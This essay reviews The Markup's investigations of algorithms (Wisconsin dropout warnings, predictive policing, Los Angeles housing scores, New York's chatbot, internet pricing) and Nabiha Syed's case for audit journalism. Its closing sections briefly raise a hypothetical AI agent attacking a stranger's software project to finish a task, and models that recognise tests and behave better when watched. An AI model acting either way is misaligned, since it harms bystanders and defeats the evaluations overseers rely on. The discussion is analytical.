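Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The software used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil, including race, family income, test scores and attendance, to estimate their chance of graduating from high school on time. Schools saw a green, yellow or red label beside each name.

Todd Feathers investigated the system for The Markup in April 2023. He obtained the unpublished results of the department's own examination of the system, so he did not need to build a model as Martinez had. When the software predicted that a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three quarters of the time. The false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students.

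In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black students at a high school near Milwaukee, wrote that they had known nothing about the system until Feathers contacted them. Newton thought the words "high risk" would discourage students who were already struggling. A department spokeswoman had told Feathers that the software was not racist but reflected a racist education system, which the state needed such tools to address.

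The high number of false alarms partly reflects where the department set the threshold for "high risk". Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied about 215,000 students and explained how the labels worked in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. The software gave each student a probability of graduating, plus or minus a margin of about 3 points. A student got the red "high risk" label if even the top of that range was below 78.5 percent, so the label applied to someone with a 70 percent chance of graduating. Just under 70 percent of students with red labels graduated, compared with about 97 percent of those with green ones. The software was fairly good at ranking students, but "high risk" was a misleading name for a group in which most students graduated.

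The racial gap is harder to interpret because "false alarm rate" can mean either the share of flagged students who go on to graduate or the share of graduates who had been flagged. Perdomo and colleagues found that among students with the same score, White students graduated more often than non-White students, so White students would tend to have the higher rate under the first meaning. The 42-point gap is probably based on the second, which would mean that Black graduates were far more likely than White graduates to have had a red label.

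The same scores could also disadvantage Black students when schools offered help. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80 percent, the software gave White students a score of about 35 percent and non-White students about 60 percent. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would reach the White students sooner, although both groups needed help equally. A red label could hurt or help a student, depending on how the school used it.

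Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped by comparing students just below the cutoff, who got a red label, with almost identical students just above it, who got a yellow one. Any jump in the graduation rate at the cutoff should therefore come from the label. The red label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but with only 1,888 students close enough to the cutoff to compare, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 2-point fall to an 11.6-point rise.

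The Markup (2023) correctly wrote that the label "may not have helped students at all", but the same numbers are also consistent with a substantial benefit. Whether the label helped mattered legally because the software used race. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told the newsroom that a government's use of race must be "narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. The software might meet that standard, but only if it prevented dropouts.

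Perdomo and colleagues also doubted that schools needed individual scores. Students' chances of graduating depended so much on their school and district that the state could use that information alone to choose whom to help and do about as well. Five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction took the scores offline on 12 October 2023, less than six months after Feathers's story. The department told administrators in a letter that it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs. The letter did not mention The Markup. In August 2026 the department still said on its page, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, that it was evaluating the system's future.

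### Crime predictions and housing scores

Geolitica, formerly called PredPol, sold police departments daily predictions of where crimes would happen. In October 2023, Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup compared 23,631 of the company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018 with the crimes later reported there. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type, a success rate below half a percent.

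Police patrols complicate this kind of test because, if officers go to the predicted place and nothing happens, the prediction may have been wrong or the officers may have scared the burglar off. The reporters therefore used predictions for places that Plainfield's police had not patrolled. Few departments could supply the records needed for this, so the test covered only one city.

The result shows that an officer who followed a prediction would almost never have found the predicted crime, but not whether the software did better than chance. Burglary on any one block during any one shift is rare, so even a useful forecast would usually be wrong. A fuller test would compare Geolitica's hits with those from a simple map of past crimes. The test also missed crimes that nobody reported to the police.

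Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police said the department had seldom used Geolitica's software, if at all, and had dropped it. Geolitica was already preparing to close at the end of 2023, so the story did not cause its closure. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, was hiring Geolitica's engineers.

Through a public records request, Colin Lecher and Maddy Varner got the scores used to help decide which homeless people in Los Angeles received priority for subsidised housing. Outreach workers asked people about their health, their contact with the police and other risks, and turned the answers into a score. The records covered more than 130,000 surveys from 2016 to 2021. In February 2023 the reporters showed that Black and Latino people received lower priority scores than White people, and that the gap between Black and White people persisted from year to year.

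The records covered so many people that the reporters did not have to worry about who had volunteered, as they had with the Facebook panel. But apart from people's answers and scores, the records included no measure of how badly each person needed housing. A lower average score would be fair if one group faced less danger, but unfair if the questions missed the dangers that group faced or if its members were less willing to tell a stranger about drug use or violence. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, which ran the system, acknowledged the problem and was already working with university researchers on a better survey. The survey's designers had announced in 2020 that they would phase it out.

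### New York's business chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners follow city rules. Lecher tested it by checking its answers to his questions against the law, and in March 2024 he reported the results with the local newsroom The City. The chatbot had told users that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash. City or state law forbids all three, with narrow exceptions.

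This test needed no statistics, because the city had put the chatbot on an official website to explain the law, and one wrong answer was enough to prove that its answers could include advice to break the law. The test doesn't show how often this happened, since Lecher chose the questions, and a reporter looking for faults will pick subjects where a mistake would matter. Estimating an error rate would require a random sample of the questions that business owners really asked, with each question asked several times because a chatbot can answer the same question differently.

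A city spokeswoman replied that the chatbot was a pilot that had already given thousands of people accurate answers, but her reply didn't show how many others had received wrong ones either. Mayor Eric Adams conceded that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, arguing that new technology improves through use. The city strengthened its warnings, telling users that answers might be inaccurate and were not legal advice. Business owners therefore still had to check the rules themselves, which the chatbot was supposed to spare them. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, who was looking for savings in the city's budget, said he would shut it down.

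## Syed's case for journalism as a check on opaque technology

Syed developed her core argument before she joined The Markup. In November 2018, while still a lawyer at BuzzFeed, she gave a lecture at Harvard, which appears in the Shorenstein Center's *Transcript of the 2018 Salant Lecture on Freedom of the Press* (2018). She said journalists had long been gatekeepers who decided what the public heard, but the internet had ended that role. She argued that they should now be guides, whose job is "deciphering the hidden systems that result in observable facts". Her model was Ida B. Wells, a Black journalist who raised $500 from Black women's clubs to research lynchings. Wells argued in 1892 that mobs had killed people for competing with white businesses or failing to show deference, not for threatening white women, as the usual story went.

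Together with her later writing and interviews, the lecture gives an argument in five steps:

1. Hidden systems shape people's lives. In her letter for the launch of The Markup, Syed called computers and networks "the architecture of our reality".
2. People cannot make decisions about these systems without facts. The letter asked whether a smartphone is worth living in a surveillance state, and who gets to decide.
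3. The facts should come from a source that does not profit from the data trade, which was her reason for the privacy promise.
4. Reporters should show their documents, data and footnotes, so that others can check the work and repeat it.
5. The findings must reach people who can use them. In AdExchanger's *Speaking Truth To Power, With The Markup's CEO Nabiha Syed*, she hoped they would reach policymakers, regulators and ordinary citizens. She and Sisi Wei later called this the "last mile" in a letter to readers of The Markup.

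The fourth step achieves less than Syed has sometimes suggested. According to TruStory FM's *Modeling the Future of News with The Markup's Nabiha Syed*, she called reporting done this way "bulletproof". But The Markup misread the odds ratios in its mortgage investigation. Openness did not prevent the mistake, though it lets readers find it. The fifth step is the hardest because it depends on people the newsroom does not control.

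### The internet price investigation

Syed still uses one investigation to explain how the steps fit together. In a 2026 podcast for MIT Solve, a programme that supports social entrepreneurs, she said reporters had collected over a million internet offers in 45 cities. They found that major providers gave some of their worst deals to lower-income and less-White neighbourhoods. The Markup released its methods, residents went to the Los Angeles city council, and the city became the first to outlaw the practice.

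Leon Yin and Aaron Sankin published the investigation in October 2022. It examined tier flattening, in which an internet provider charges the same price for very different speeds. AT&T charged $55 a month for its basic plan whether the line carried 300 megabits per second (Mbps) or less than one.

Internet providers' websites let customers look up the plans available at an address. The Markup's *How We Uncovered Disparities in Internet Deals* (2022) explains how the reporters automated these searches, using a method from Princeton researchers. In each census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people, they sampled 10 percent of the addresses they had and recorded the cheapest plan at each. They then matched each address to the area's income and racial make-up and, where they could, to 1930s maps that had graded neighbourhoods for mortgage lending, partly by race.

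The reporters ran 1,606,964 searches. About 455,000 found no service, which left 1,151,430 offers in 45 cities, the total Syed cites. The analysis of who got the worst deals used 848,618 of these offers, from 38 cities. Yin and Sankin dropped places where almost everyone got the same speed. They also dropped some cities that were not the largest in their state, according to The Markup's *See the Neighborhoods Internet Providers Excluded from Fast Internet* (2023). Syed's figure is right for the data collected, but the finding she attaches to it comes from about three quarters of the offers.

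One of the dropped cities was Baltimore, where 99 percent of Verizon's offers were slow. Comparing neighbourhoods within a city cannot reveal a problem that affects the whole city. The four companies were also less independent than they look. EarthLink made a third of the analysed offers, mostly over lines leased from AT&T, so its results largely reflect AT&T's choices about where to upgrade.

The reporters defined slow service as speeds below 25 Mbps, the federal threshold for broadband at the time. They counted a disparity when the share of addresses offered slow service differed by at least 5 percentage points between two groups. They then used logistic regression to adjust for population density, the number of competing providers and the share of households that already had broadband.

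| Comparison within each city | Cities tested | Cities with a disparity | Cities with a disparity after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-income and upper-income areas | 38 | 35 | 26 |
| Least-White and most-White areas | 32 | 21 | 10 |
| Areas graded "hazardous" and areas with the top two grades | 22 | 22 | 13 |

The Markup concluded that the disparities "remained in most cases" after adjustment, which is true for income and the old mortgage grades but not for race. The reporters also tested race and income in separate models, so income could explain some of the remaining racial gap.

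The adjustment may have removed too much, however. Broadband subscription rates changed the results for income and race more often than the other two factors did. People may decline to subscribe because the only service available is slow, in which case adjusting for subscriptions would hide part of the harm. The evidence is strong that poorer areas got worse deals, but uncertain on whether there was a separate racial gap.

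None of the companies disputed that they charged the same price for different speeds. AT&T called the analysis "fundamentally flawed" because it left out discounted plans, which a $30 federal subsidy could make free for eligible households. But only about a third of eligible households in 30 large cities had signed up for the subsidy, which lowered bills without increasing speeds. The trade group USTelecom said old networks can cost more to run than fibre. Higher running costs could explain why slow service was not cheaper, but not why poor areas had more of it.

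The Markup's story recipe, *Investigate Which Neighborhoods in Your City Are Offered the Worst Internet Deals* (2022), gave other newsrooms the data, code, address-level maps and suggestions for interviews. Nine local outlets had used the data by May 2023, but local stories were not always accurate. Axios' *D.C.'s low-income households are routinely offered slower internet plans* (2022) reported that nearly twice as many households in Washington's poorer areas got slow offers as in its richer ones. The Markup's figures were 32 percent and 13 percent, a difference of almost two and a half times.

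### What Los Angeles adopted

In Los Angeles, AT&T was 21 percentage points more likely to offer slow service in the poorest areas than in the richest. On 24 January 2024 the city council voted 13–0 for a motion on "digital discrimination", meaning worse internet service or terms for disadvantaged neighbourhoods. The Markup's *Los Angeles Becomes First U.S. City to Outlaw Digital Discrimination* (2024) described the motion as a ban. According to KFI AM 640's *LA City Council Moves to Improve Internet Access Equity* (2024), the motion sought to update city law so that officials could investigate complaints of digital discrimination. It directed the civil rights department to inform residents, track complaints and forward them to the Federal Communications Commission, the national regulator. The motion's sponsor, Marqueece Harris-Dawson, said there was no "specific timeline" for the new policy,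 according to LAist's *Los Angeles Cracks Down On 'Digital Discrimination' By Internet Service Providers*.

The city has since shown little sign of using it. In September 2025 LA Civil Rights (2025), the department responsible, announced nearly $230,000 in penalties over the previous year and described five cases, none against an internet provider. The list of enforcement areas in its *Human Relations Commission* (2025) does not mention digital discrimination. A complaint about a provider might count as discrimination in commerce, which is listed. But the protected categories include race and source of income, not how much people earn, and The Markup's evidence was strongest on income.

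The motion also asked officials to consider the FCC's definition of digital discrimination, which covered policies with unequal effects even if nobody intended them. In May 2026 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's digital discrimination rules, partly because Congress had not authorised the agency to ban unintentional discrimination, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Eighth Circuit Vacates the FCC's 2023 "Digital Discrimination" Rule* (2026). Community Networks' *Another Blow to Digital Equity* reported that the FCC had never enforced the rules. The ruling is a problem for outside audits generally, because they can measure unequal results but can seldom prove intent.

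The Markup also shares the credit for the council's vote. Community Networks' *LA Leads Way In Push To Leverage FCC's New Digital Discrimination Rules* attributes the measure mainly to Digital Equity LA, a coalition of about 70 local groups that had published its own report on prices in 2022. In its letter to the council, Digital Equity LA (2024) cited The Markup alongside that report and work from the University of California, Santa Barbara. The Markup gave independent evidence to people who were already campaigning, which fits Syed's fifth step well. Repeating the address searches could show whether residents now get better offers.

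### Citations and lawsuits as evidence of impact

Syed's Mozilla biography lists 21 references in Congress to The Markup's work and dozens of class actions. These show that people with some power read the work, but not that laws or companies changed as a result.

Syed and Wei were more careful in their letter to readers of The Markup about the CalMatters merger. They wrote that nearly every month since June 2022, lawyers had filed a new "proposed" class action, one that no court had yet certified, over the sharing of protected information. The Meta Pixel cases have since had mixed results. Changes the reporters could observe, such as hospitals removing the pixel from their booking pages, are better evidence of impact.

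Syed told AdExchanger that "surprise and shock" lead to lawsuits, because nobody expects Facebook to learn about a doctor's appointment. That probably explains part of the difference between the hospital and internet stories. Another reason is that patients could sue under wiretap and privacy laws, while the FCC's rules, as the campaigner Bill Callahan told Community Networks, gave communities no clear route to a formal hearing.

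### The advocacy objection and the limits of a newsroom

Syed said in her Harvard lecture that a journalist who exposes wrongdoing clearly wants something to change, and she does not claim that accountability reporting is neutral. The Markup ends its articles with the statement "We don't only investigate technology. We instigate change." This stance raises a worry similar to the one behind the 2019 split, that a newsroom with a cause may reach its conclusions too early.

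Syed argues that reporters can have a purpose if they let others check their evidence. The internet investigation partly supports her. Yin and Sankin's conclusion overstated their result, but they published the result itself, so readers can see that the racial gap mostly disappeared after adjustment. They also disclosed that the union representing The Markup's staff belonged to the Communications Workers of America, which had published research criticising AT&T. Openness is less useful for judging a newsroom's choice of subjects, because readers cannot inspect investigations it never began.

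At the Harvard lecture, the legal scholar Martha Minow asked how Syed's guides would differ from those on Fox News. Syed replied that Fox already had its guides and had almost mastered journalism built around personalities. Asked later about the fragmented media, she said some outlets do not appear to act in good faith, but she did not want the law to decide who counts as a journalist. She admitted she had not solved the problem. Publishing data offers a partial test, since an outlet that invents its facts has little data to publish.

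She also acknowledged what journalists lack. According to the Shorenstein Center's transcript, she called insurance "an invisible puppeteer of behavior", because reporters without it censor themselves when someone threatens to sue. She proposed legal aid for journalists in every state and wanted to test whether they could obtain records from companies that do public work. The Markup had more money and legal expertise than most newsrooms, but it still could not force a company to hand over its code or compensate anyone. Even the internet searches relied on a donated network of home internet connections, which made providers less likely to block them.

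### Present harms and catastrophic AI

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Syed and Wei applied this argument to AI in The Markup's newsletter *Worried about what AI means for the future?* (2023). They urged readers to worry about the present, writing that algorithms were already doing harm because they were "super-unintelligent" and reflected people's decisions. Their examples included medical portals that leaked patients' information and systems that allocated housing and donated organs. They did not rule out larger dangers, and answered "Maybe" to their own question of whether AI might have "unknowable human consequences".

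Michael Reilly, The Markup's managing editor, went further in a newsletter, suggesting that technology executives might talk about the apocalypse as marketing, since products that sound dangerous attract attention and money (Reilly, 2024). He called the subject a "fantasy" that distracted people from systems such as Wisconsin's dropout warnings. A commercial motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not show the claim is false.

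By 2026 Syed was leading the Mozilla Foundation, and her proposals had become more specific. She told MIT Solve that AI systems should be open and auditable so that people can find and correct problems. She compared AI to cars and toasters, which became safer after evidence of injuries led to seat belts and product testing. She also recommended small, local models for many tasks and said using ChatGPT for everything was "like using a crane to pick up a pencil".

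Syed would generally rather watch a poorly understood technology closely than ban it, but she makes an exception for chatbots that act as friends or partners to children. She argued that children are still learning how to form attachments and that "we should not allow them to go down this pathway", partly because nobody fully understands the consequences. When her interviewer asked whether such decisions should depend on foreseeable harm, reversibility, consent or the concentration of power, Syed said they should depend on all four.

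People who fear catastrophic AI could use the same test against Syed, arguing that if irreversible harm justifies keeping chatbots from children, it also justifies limits on systems that might one day cause a disaster. Seat belts came after researchers had studied crashes, but a large enough catastrophe would leave no chance to learn from it. Openness can make harm harder to undo, because a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot take back the copies.

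People with this fear could also object to the word "super-unintelligent". If an AI system with internet access attacked a stranger's software project to finish a task, the people who gave it that access would share the blame, as Syed and Wei would expect, but the system would hardly be unintelligent. Close watching might not give enough warning either, because some models remark that they are being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use.

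A hypothetical case can show that a system's abilities, as well as its crudeness, could cause harm, but not that a catastrophe is likely. Syed and Wei's advice made sense for a small newsroom that was good at measuring harm from systems already in use. It is harder to defend as a general ranking of AI's dangers, because records of past harm cannot show what more capable systems might do.

### Audits without permission and access by agreement

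Reporters could not use the methods they applied to internet prices to look for dangerous abilities in an unreleased model, because there is no public record yet of its effects on people. Studying such a model usually requires the developer's cooperation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5 with OpenAI's cooperation before the model's release in August 2025. A developer that grants access can also set terms, including what the evaluator may test and publish.

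In return, an evaluator may see things that no outside audit could reach, such as a company's internal records or a model's behaviour without its usual safeguards. It can then compare the company's public safety claims with this material.

The disadvantage is that readers cannot check that material themselves. Anyone who doubts Yin and Sankin can download the internet offers and run the analysis again. AT&T saw a draft of their method before publication, but it could not redact the findings or decide which addresses they searched. AT&T could have tried to block the searches, and changes to Facebook's code did disrupt Citizen Browser, but reporters can often find another way to collect public information. An evaluator that loses a company's permission has no comparable way to regain access to an unreleased model.
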